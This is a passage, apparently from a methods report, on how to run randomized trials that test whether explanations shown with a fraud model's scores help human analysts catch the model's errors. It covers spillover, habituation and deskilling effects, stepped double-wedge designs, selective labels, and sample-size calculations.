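Most studies include a group without explanations, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* argues that this comparison is too weak when the outcome is satisfaction, because almost any explanation will please people more than none. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends adding a group that sees other explanations, such as random ones. Shymanski and colleagues note that few researchers do this, and cite a study in which placebo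 explanations strongly increased people's agreement with a classifier.

A placebo explanation can be true but uninformative. In the chess study, one placebo described the recommended move as "the most advantageous", which learners already knew because the program had recommended it. Lukassen and colleagues instead used text written for a different case, which matches a real explanation in length and style but may contain false statements about the current case. A false statement about a live order could lose the merchant a sale, so it would be safer to use an uninformative sentence on live orders and try the mismatched text on past ones.

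The groups also need the same facts. Lukassen and colleagues tested explanations that put attributions and accuracy figures into words, so they compared readers who had the text and the figures with readers who had only the figures. The readers, which were language models, reported an average confidence of 3.33 out of 5 with neither, 3.81 with the figures and 3.92 with both, so most of the rise came from the figures. If the merchant's panel also lists a customer's earlier orders, the score-only group should see that list too. Otherwise, an effect of the extra records may be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

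### Randomizing orders, analysts, teams or days

The merchant could show the explanation on a random half of orders. Each analyst would then review some orders with it and some without, so differences in skill between analysts would largely cancel out, and even a small team could produce a fairly precise result.

Analysts carry habits from one order to the next. After fifty explanations that mention mismatched addresses, an analyst may start checking the addresses on every order. This carryover is called spillover, or interference. If it improves her decisions both with and without explanations, the trial will show little difference between the two, and the merchant may wrongly conclude that the explanations are useless.

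Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how such habits might form. People may respond more to a tool the more often they see it. They may respond less if it raises more alarms than they can act on, or if they learn that it is often wrong. In the simplest version, the chance that a person gives way when she disagrees with the tool is

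J = b + a × (share of her cases on which she sees the tool)

Suppose b is 0.2 and a is 0.4. When an analyst disagrees with the model, she follows its recommendation 40% of the time if she sees recommendations on half of her orders, and 60% of the time if she sees them on all of her orders. Suppose also that in 30 of every 100 orders, the model recommends rejection when she would have approved, and that they agree on the rest. If the merchant randomizes by order, it will find that the recommendations add 0.4 × 30 = 12 rejections per 100 orders. Once it shows them on every order, they will add 0.6 × 30 = 18. If too many alarms make people less responsive, the trial will overestimate the effect instead.

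This kind of spillover is hard to detect afterwards. Raji and Liu point out that the test for it in the Dane County bail trial used only the order of the hearings, so it could not have detected a habit that depended on how often the judge saw the printout.

Randomizing by analyst avoids the problem, because each person uses only one screen. But analysts differ in skill, and in a group of six, one unusually good analyst could decide the result. Colleagues also talk about a tool and compete for shared resources, such as intensive-care beds in Wang and Baiocchi's example. At the merchant, if explanations made some analysts escalate more orders, senior staff would have less time for the orders that other analysts escalate.

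Randomizing whole teams or sites keeps most of these effects within one group. But forty analysts in four teams provide much less information than forty who work independently, because people in the same team share a manager, a workload and habits.

The merchant could also randomly switch the explanation on or off for everyone each day. This is easy to run, but analysts will carry habits from one day to the next, and a sale or holiday can make one day's orders unlike another's. Switching monthly would give old habits time to fade, but the trial would contain very few periods.

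The choice of unit also changes what the experiment measures. Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein (2014), in *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments*, discuss hiding the comments under some Facebook stories. Randomizing each pairing of a viewer and a story measures how people respond to one story with hidden comments. Randomizing viewers means some people see only stories with hidden comments, which could change how many stories they read. Randomizing stories means the comments on some stories are hidden from everyone, so people may also be influenced by how much others have commented. A merchant that plans to explain every order needs to know how analysts behave when they always have explanations, so it should randomize analysts or teams if it has enough of them.

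Whatever the unit, its assignment has to stay the same each time someone opens the case. Bakshy and colleagues do this with a hash function, which turns an identifier and the name of the experiment into a number that looks random but never changes. If the merchant randomizes by order and hashes the order number, an analyst and the senior colleague she escalates it to will see the same screen.

### Silent deployment

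In silent deployment, the model runs on every case and the system records its output but doesn't show it on screen. Researchers can then count how often analysts in the no-model group reach the model's recommended decision on their own, as researchers did in Dane County.

The merchant can treat explanations in the same way, generating and recording one for every order in the score-only group without showing it to the analyst. Once the true outcomes are known, researchers can pick out the orders where the model was wrong and the explanation highlighted a mistyped postcode, then compare analysts who saw the explanation with analysts who didn't. Without the hidden explanations, they couldn't find the matching orders in the score-only group. Generating explanations for both groups also makes it easier to keep loading times equal, so that a slow panel doesn't distort the comparison.

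Wang and Baiocchi assume that the model stays the same throughout the trial. If the merchant has to retrain it, every group should switch to the new version at the same time.

### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which at least some people used a tool more than once. Only 51 dealt with how the tool's effect changed with use or lingered after people lost access to it. Researchers randomized people in 189 trials, individual decisions in 52 and groups of people in 11. Another 21 trials compared the same people before and after they got help, without randomizing, and the remaining one had no specified method. The median trial had only 28 decisions per person, which leaves little time for habits to form.

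These counts are approximate. The AI tool Elicit found the papers and extracted the data, and a researcher then corrected many of its entries, including 36 on whether a trial had dealt with repeated use.

Wang and Baiocchi propose four estimands, which are the exact quantities an experiment aims to estimate. Mₜ is the average outcome at time t across all decision-makers. A row of ones (assisted) and zeros (unassisted) represents each person's history, and the digit after the comma represents the decision at time t.

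- **Global effect:** τₜ = Mₜ(1…1, 1) − Mₜ(0…0, 0). This compares people who have always had assistance with people who have never had it.
- **Immediate effect:** δₜ = Mₜ(0…0, 1) − Mₜ(0…0, 0). This compares people who get assistance for the first time at time t with people who have never had it.
- **Habituation effect:** Δₜ = Mₜ(1…1, 1) − Mₜ(0…0, 1). This compares long-term users with first-time users.
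- **Skilling effect:** λₜ = Mₜ(1…1, 0) − Mₜ(0…0, 0). This compares people who have just lost assistance with people who never had it.

Suppose these are the error rates of four groups of analysts in the same week:

| History of assistance | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Never assisted | 20% |
| Assisted for the first time | 15% |
| Assisted for a long time | 18% |
| Assisted for a long time, then withdrawn | 23% |

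The global effect is 18 − 20 = −2 points, the immediate effect is 15 − 20 = −5, the habituation effect is 18 − 15 = +3, and the skilling effect is 23 − 20 = +3. The outcome is an error rate, so negative numbers are improvements. Wang and Baiocchi use outcomes for which higher is better, so positive numbers are improvements in their work.

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here −5 + 3 = −2. A one-day trial would show a five-point improvement, but over the long term the merchant would get only two points. If the system then failed, the merchant's analysts would make more mistakes than if they had never used it.

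The groups have to be compared in the same week because the work can change. Suppose assistance lowered errors by six points in the first week and by two points in the twentieth, when the error rates were those in the table. The benefit shrank by four points, but habituation accounts for only three. The other point comes from a change in the immediate effect, from −6 to −5, perhaps because thieves changed their methods or the unassisted analysts gained experience.

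If a tool does harm at first but improves with use, analysts could practise on past orders before using it on live ones. If its benefit fades, analysts may be relying on it too much or ignoring it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. The merchant could also check whether analysts are following wrong advice more often or correct advice less often than before.

### Colonoscopies without AI

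In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. A randomized trial at four Polish centres switched this tool on or off by date.

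The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This before-and-after comparison was observational, although the centres were taking part in a randomized trial. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) notes that the patients could have differed in other ways, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical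 reasoning, adds season and general trends over time as possible explanations. The review found no other direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The outcome was the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

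| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI. But everyone went through the periods in the same order, so ordinary learning might have hidden a loss of skill. Some of the less experienced doctors also did few examinations in the last period. In the other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), half of the examination rooms at one centre had AI, and detection in examinations without AI did not decline over three years.

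Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Working without AI may have a stronger effect on people who still use it on other days, and that effect could fade once they stop using it altogether. None of these studies measured the skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it, because none randomly assigned some doctors never to use AI and compared them with former users in the same months.

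The Polish result, if real, would also affect trials that switch AI on and off for the same doctors. Zhou reports that Budzyń and colleagues ask whether such trials make AI look better than it is by making doctors worse without it. A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% on days without AI would add six percentage points to its apparent benefit.

### The stepped double-wedge design

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double-wedge* design, in which some people start using the tool at different times and others stop at different times. With four months, there are eight groups:

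| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | On | On | On | On |
| Stop in month 4 | On | On | On | Off |
| Stop in month 3 | On | On | Off | Off |
| Stop in month 2 | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Start in month 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| Start in month 3 | Off | Off | On | On |
| Start in month 4 | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Never | Off | Off | Off | Off |

In month 3, analysts in the "always" and "stop in month 4" groups have had the tool throughout, while those in the "never" and "start in month 4" groups have not had it. Comparing these two sets gives the global effect. Comparing new starters with analysts who have not had the tool gives the immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new starters gives the habituation effect, and comparing analysts who have just stopped with those who have not had the tool gives the skilling effect.

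Wang and Baiocchi treat each period as a single decision. Month-long periods are more practical, but an analyst can form habits in much less time, so the immediate effect is easier to isolate with shorter periods.

The design is less precise in later periods because many people don't count towards the global effect. With 80 analysts in eight equal groups, 60 count in month 2, 40 in month 3 and 20 in month 4. A simpler trial, in which half of the analysts always have the tool and half never do, would use all 80 every month. Its margin of error in month 4 would be about half as large, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

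Wang and Baiocchi reduce this drawback by making the groups unequal. They derive the group sizes that minimize the worst-case combined error of the four estimates. For four periods, their formula puts about 18% of people in the "never" group, 15% in "always", 12% to 15% in each starting group and 8% to 11% in each stopping group. The "never" group is the largest because three of the four estimates use it.

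Randomizing individual decisions is more precise but biased when habits carry over. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who followed advice more the more they used it. To estimate the average global effect more accurately, the double wedge needed about 175 decision-makers when habits were strong and nearly 3,700 when they were weak. But only the double wedge estimates the other three effects without further assumptions about how people's behaviour changes.

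### From assistance to explanation

To test an explanation instead of a whole tool, the merchant would keep the score on every screen and switch only the explanation on and off. "Never" then means score only, and the global effect is the difference between always showing the score with an explanation and always showing it alone. The analysts should be familiar with the score before the trial begins, or they will be learning to use the score and the explanation at the same time.

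The merchant should also calculate each effect separately for right and wrong advice. An invented example shows why:

| | Never explained | First explanations | After long use | Explanations withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 90% | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| Wrong advice followed | 60% | 45% | 58% | 50% |
| Gap | 30 points | 43 points | 36 points | 41 points |

For wrong advice, the immediate effect is −15 points, but the habituation effect is +13, so after long use the explanations barely reduce overreliance. The skilling effect is −10. Analysts whose explanations were removed catch more of the model's mistakes than analysts who never had any, and more than those who still have them. They may have learned where the model tends to go wrong. If so, the merchant might do better to use explanations for occasional training than to show them on every order.

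Designers of explanations hope people will gradually get better at telling right advice from wrong, but randomizing by order can hide much of this learning. Wang and Baiocchi model the problem. If always seeing explanations would eventually add 20 percentage points of accuracy through this learning, a long trial that showed them on a random half of orders would underestimate the gain by about 10 points.

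If analysts also started and stopped seeing placebo explanations at different times, the merchant would need nearly twice as many groups. The merchant could instead add one group that sees placebos throughout and compare it each month with the analysts who have had real explanations throughout. If real explanations helped more than placebos at first but not later, analysts may have stopped reading the real ones.

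Analysts who skip the explanations should stay in the group the merchant assigned them to. Those who read every explanation are probably more careful than those who don't, so comparing the two would mix the effect of the panel with the effect of being careful.

A team of three, like the one in the merchant's earlier experiments, is too small to split into eight groups. It could still randomize by order and vary the share of orders with explanations, for example 20% in some months and 80% in others, with the months chosen at random. Raji and Liu describe how economists use varying shares like this to study interference. If the explanation's apparent effect changed with the share over enough months, habits would probably be carrying over between orders, and a trial at 50% would be a poor guide to the effect at 100%.

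## True outcomes, rare errors and sample size

However the merchant assigns its screens, it can't tell good overrides from bad ones until it knows which recommendations were wrong. In a live queue it learns this late, and for rejected orders it may never learn it. A good model also errs rarely, so even a trial with complete records may contain too few mistakes to study.

### Waiting for chargebacks

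An online merchant usually learns of a fraud from a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank reverses the payment. Microsoft's system labelled every purchase as honest and changed the label only when a chargeback arrived, according to *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018). A companion paper by the same researchers, *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018), reports that a chargeback could take up to 12 weeks to arrive.

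An early analysis therefore overstates the accuracy of analysts who override recommendations to reject. If the model recommends rejecting a fraudulent order and the analyst approves it, her decision looks correct until the chargeback arrives. An explanation that led analysts to approve more such orders might look helpful after two weeks but harmful after twelve. The merchant should set a waiting period before the trial starts and exclude any order that has not completed it.

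*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a live test of Daredevil, a check that asks buyers to verify their payment method. Of the 7,612 payments that Daredevil passed, 12 led to chargebacks, though there may have been more frauds that victims didn't report. The paper calls the resulting 0.16% a false negative rate, but it is the share of passed payments that proved fraudulent. A false negative rate is the share of all frauds that passed the check, and calculating it requires knowing how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were fraudulent.

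### Orders that nobody ships

Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had lent money and the model would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. But there was no repayment record for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have made.

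Randomization solves part of the problem. As in the Dane County bail trial, both groups should contain about the same number of honest orders, so a group that approves more of them must have rejected fewer. D’Amour points out that this works only if the outcome depends on the decision itself and not on how someone reached it. The merchant can apply the method to orders that the model recommended rejecting. Suppose each group receives 1,000 of them:

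| | Score only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and proved honest | 80 | 100 |
| Approved and proved fraudulent | 60 | 50 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 860 | 850 |

With explanations, the analysts override 20 more wrong recommendations and 10 fewer right ones, which is clearly better. But the merchant can't calculate what share of the wrong recommendations they override, because it doesn't know how many of the 860 rejected orders were honest. If 120 were honest, the score-only analysts overrode 80 of 200 wrong recommendations, and explanations raised the rate from 40% to 50%. If 720 were honest, the rate rose only from 10% to 12.5%.

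To find out, the merchant can approve a random sample of the orders it would otherwise reject. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about the payments company Stripe, Manapat recommends adding a little randomness to a live system for this purpose. In a field test at Microsoft, Li and colleagues recorded every decision in a sample of at most 3% of transactions but approved all the purchases that would have been rejected.

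Suppose the merchant releases 100 of 2,000 rejected orders at random, and 30 prove honest. It can estimate that about 600 of the 2,000 were honest, with a 95% range of roughly 420 to 780. The other 70 orders go to thieves. If each is worth $300, they cost the merchant $63,000, because it counts each dollar of approved fraud as a three-dollar loss. A cheaper audit would send the random sample to a senior analyst, who would phone the customers. This avoids shipping cameras to thieves, but the analyst's judgments are less certain than chargebacks.

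A court can't release people at random to see what they do. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews methods for such settings. Some use differences in leniency, since a lenient reviewer's approvals reveal outcomes that a strict reviewer's rejections would have hidden. Others assume that a case was bad if several reviewers would consistently reject it. That assumption is dangerous in a trial of explanations, because if a persuasive explanation misled every reviewer in the same way, their shared mistake would be recorded as the true outcome.

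### Expert panels

When no later event will show who was right, as with most of MIT Solve's subjective judgments, researchers can ask experts. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) explains that medical researchers often do this because many conditions have no error-free test. In the trial protocol *Evaluation of a Community-Based AI-Assisted Visual Impairment Screening Model*, three ophthalmologists judge each case independently, without knowing which group the patient was in, and the majority decides. Judging independently matters because "strong personalities" can sway a meeting, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

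Deciding what the experts should see is harder. The protocol for a study of bowel scans, *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, describes the dilemma. A panel that sees the result of the test under study may rely on it and make the test look too accurate, but without it the panel may lack information needed for a correct diagnosis. In a trial of explanations, the experts should probably see the whole case file but not the model's recommendation or reasons, since a text that persuades reviewers may persuade experts too. A commentary on a study of animal X-rays, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticizes a worse arrangement, in which the AI's reading counted towards the consensus used to judge it.

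Panels also make mistakes, and these distort the results more when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the panel misjudges 5% of cases in each direction. The panel correctly marks about 48 of the wrong recommendations as wrong, but it also marks about 48 right ones as wrong, so about half of the errors it reports are not errors. If explanations raise the override rate from 40% to 50% for wrong recommendations and leave it at 10% for right ones, the measured rate for recommendations the panel marked as wrong will rise only from 25% to 30%.

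Routine decisions are an even weaker standard. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, a study of eye scans, clinicians' routine decisions matched senior graders' judgments 93.2% of the time. A researcher who treated routine decisions as the truth could not study a model that is wrong in 5% of cases, because those decisions differ from the senior graders' judgments in 6.8% of cases.

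### How many wrong predictions a trial needs

Suppose the merchant can find out which recommendations were wrong. Analysts who see only the score override 40% of them, and the merchant would adopt an explanation that raised this to 50%. By convention, a trial should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. It should also use a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The number of cases follows in four steps:

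1. **Chance variation.** With *n* wrong predictions in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two override rates is √[(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n] = √(0.49 / n).
2. **Distance to clear.** A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that line, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total.
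3. **Wrong predictions.** Setting 0.10 = 2.8 × √(0.49 / n) and solving for n gives 2.8² × 0.49 / 0.10² = 384 in each group.
4. **Cases.** If the model is wrong 5% of the time, 384 wrong predictions take 384 / 0.05 = 7,680 cases, or about 7,700 in each group.

This treats every decision as independent, but a sceptical analyst tends to override again and again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike two decisions by the same reviewer are, compared with decisions by different reviewers. If each reviewer sees *m* wrong predictions, each of those decisions partly repeats the other m − 1, and the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

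1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

for 20 wrong predictions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05. Each group then needs 384 × 1.95, or about 750, wrong predictions. That means 750 / 0.05 = 15,000 cases and 750 / 20 = 37.5, so 38, reviewers. A trial with two groups needs 30,000 cases and 76 people, and adding a placebo group and a group without the model doubles both figures.

Running the trial for longer can't make up for a lack of reviewers. With 20 reviewers per group, each would have to see 456 wrong predictions, which means reviewing more than 9,000 cases. With 19 per group, no number of cases would be enough, because each extra decision by the same people adds less and less information about how other people would behave.

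A more accurate model requires a larger trial because its errors are rarer. With a 1% error rate, a trial needs 38,400 cases per group to include 384 wrong predictions, even before allowing for analysts' habits. The merchant's review queue is an easier place to run a trial, since it contains the orders that are hard for the model to classify. If the model is wrong on 20% of them, 3,750 orders per group are enough, but the trial still needs 38 analysts per group, and the merchant has three in all. Randomizing by order would require fewer analysts, but their habits might carry over between orders.

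Mistakes by a panel increase the required sample size further. Detecting the diluted rise from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250 apparent errors per group instead of 384. The required sample size also varies between tasks. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a toolkit for explanation studies, used results from its own pilots to calculate that comparing accuracy across six conditions needed a sample of 154 on one dataset and 22,395 on another.

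### Oversampling and planted errors

One way to get more errors is to fill the trial with cases where the model is unsure. This tests whether explanations help with low-confidence errors, which a confidence score may already flag, but provides little evidence about high-confidence ones. Reviewers who see an unusual number of doubtful cases may also become more suspicious. The merchant can avoid this effect on reviewers by leaving their queue unchanged and checking the outcomes of extra low-confidence orders only in the audit, then weighting the results back to the normal mix.

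Choosing cases by their true category may not add many AI errors to the sample. The breast-screening study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* deliberately included 95 cancers among 220 patients, but the AI missed only eight of those cancers.

Researchers can also plant errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment produced 324 decisions about wrong advice from 1,350 readings, whereas an AI with a 5% error rate would have required 6,480. But a hospital is unlikely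 to keep an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, and radiologists who knew its real error rate might treat its advice differently.

The error rate matters because people look less carefully for things they rarely find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but an experiment that makes errors common could easily overestimate the share of errors people catch at work.

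Airport X-ray machines routinely insert pictures of guns and bombs into the images of passengers' luggage to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated such images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to recognize these signs of a fake image instead of the threats themselves.

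Planted model errors can look fake. If a researcher changes a fraud score from 300 to 600, the attributions will still add up to 300, and an analyst could notice the mismatch without knowing anything about fraud. It would be better to put past orders that the model got wrong back into the queue with their original scores and explanations.

Even realistic errors change people's opinion of a model. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI worse when it missed people more often. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which mistakes on easy tasks lowered people's opinion of a model's accuracy more than mistakes on hard tasks did. Blatant planted errors could make analysts in both groups override everything.

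### Pooling sites and replaying past cases

Ten merchants with eight analysts each would have enough reviewers between them. They should randomize within each merchant, so that a strict manager doesn't affect only one group. However, the merchants probably use different models with different weaknesses. An explanation that exposes mistyped addresses may help where those cause most of the errors and do nothing elsewhere, so the average effect would not be accurate for either kind of merchant. The merchants should agree beforehand on what counts as an override and report each merchant's result as well as the average.

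Replaying past cases is much cheaper. The outcomes are known, the researcher can include as many errors as she likes, and no customer is affected. But the files contain true outcomes mostly for approved orders, so the selective labels problem applies here too. People also behave differently in a replay. One analyst in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment found it much less stressful than real work because there were far fewer orders to review in the time available. Some analysts seem to have checked the explanations against the order details more thoroughly than they would at work. Replay may therefore show how an explanation can help a careful reader who isn't in a hurry.

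### Consent and harm

The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study gave written consent, so they knew they were taking part but not which cases were planted. The researchers gave the planted images fictitious names, and only if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one did they tell her it was planted. Fraud analysts could agree to the same arrangement. They should also know whether their employer will see the results, since people who fear for their jobs will check more carefully than usual.

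Customers and patients can't consent to a mistake they don't know about, so nobody should attach an invented score to a live case where it could hurt someone. Planted files don't belong to real patients, but reviewing them takes time away from real cases. Releasing suspected frauds is hard to justify, because cardholders who never agreed to the trial have to notice the theft and dispute the charge. Researchers can avoid all these risks by inventing both the disease and the AI, as *Warning people about the risk of AI error* did partly for ethical reasons, but then no participant has relevant expertise.

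### AI models as participants

Language models would be a far cheaper source of decisions than 76 analysts. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested this idea in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) by giving 14 models versions of the tasks from five published studies and checking whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

In one study of reliance, which used a census data task, people had done best with an AI's advice and similar examples, worse with no AI, and worst with advice and highlighted features. All 14 models' rankings of these conditions correlated positively with the human ranking, but only four matched it exactly. With three conditions, half of all possible rankings correlate positively with the human one, so each model's agreement is weak evidence by itself. On a second task, text classification, the models were so accurate alone that explanations had little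 room to help.

The test also had no score-only condition, so it can't show whether models predict what an explanation adds to advice. It measured accuracy but didn't count overrides of right and wrong advice separately. Kenny and colleagues compare only rankings because they don't expect a model's scores to match people's, but a merchant needs to know the size of an effect to decide whether the explanation is worth the time. Also, 10,000 answers from one model aren't equivalent to answers from 10,000 reviewers, because the model's answers vary by chance and not because of differences in training or temperament. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to tests with people. The merchant could use it to drop the least promising of ten panel designs before asking analysts to try the rest.

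### When the model changes

If a trial lasts for months, the model may change before it ends. Suppose the merchant retrains its model halfway through and the error rate falls from 5% to 3%. The 15,000 cases in each group will then contain about 600 wrong predictions instead of 750, and the analysts will have learned to watch for mistakes that the model no longer makes. The merchant should freeze the model if it safely can. Otherwise, it should record which version produced each recommendation and analyse the periods separately before combining them.

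Written explanations can change even if the classifier doesn't, because another company may update the language model that writes them. During the trial described in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, ChatGPT gave similar advice about a patient with chest pain until August 2023. By May 2024, it sometimes answered the same prompts by recommending an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. A merchant should use a fixed version of the language model and save every text that analysts see.

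### What would show that an explanation works

An explanation helps people know when not to trust a model if they override more of its wrong advice without a comparable rise in overrides of right advice. A trial has to check more than this, because right advice is so much more common. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong:

| | Score only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden (out of 50) | 20 (40%) | 25 (50%) |
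| Right advice overridden (out of 950) | 95 (10%) | 114 (12%) |
| Right decisions | 875 | 861 |

Overrides rise by ten points on wrong advice and only two on right advice, so the analysts have become better at telling the two apart. Yet they make 14 more mistakes, because the explanation prevents five and causes 19. It would improve accuracy only if it raised overrides of right advice by less than about half a point. It could still save money if the five mistakes it prevents cost more than the 19 it causes. At the merchant, approving a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as rejecting an honest order of the same value, so the explanation would roughly break even if all five were approved frauds and all 19 were rejected honest orders.

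The group with explanations therefore also has to get better outcomes than the score-only group, with each mistake weighted by how serious it is. A trial large enough to detect the rise in overrides of wrong advice may be too small to show whether outcomes are better. Detecting a rise in overrides of correct advice from 10% to 10.5% would take more than 50,000 correct recommendations in each group.

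The gain has to last after users get used to the panel and be worth the extra time. If an explanation adds 16 seconds per order, as TreeSHAP did for the merchant's analysts, 1,000 orders take almost four and a half extra hours. Preventing one $300 fraud, which costs the merchant $900, would probably pay for those hours. Extra escalations also count against the gain.

Several results would count against an explanation. If overrides rise equally on right and wrong advice, the explanation has made people generally suspicious, and if they fall equally, it has made people compliant. If a placebo explanation works as well, the real explanation's content isn't what helps. An improvement that appears only on planted errors, or only in the first month, doesn't justify keeping the explanation panel on every screen. Higher trust or confidence doesn't make up for any of these failures.

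A result that isn't statistically significant may leave it unclear whether an explanation helps or harms. If overrides of wrong advice rise by two points in a trial with 100 wrong predictions per group, the 95% range runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 16. That range includes both serious harm and the ten-point gain the merchant hoped for.
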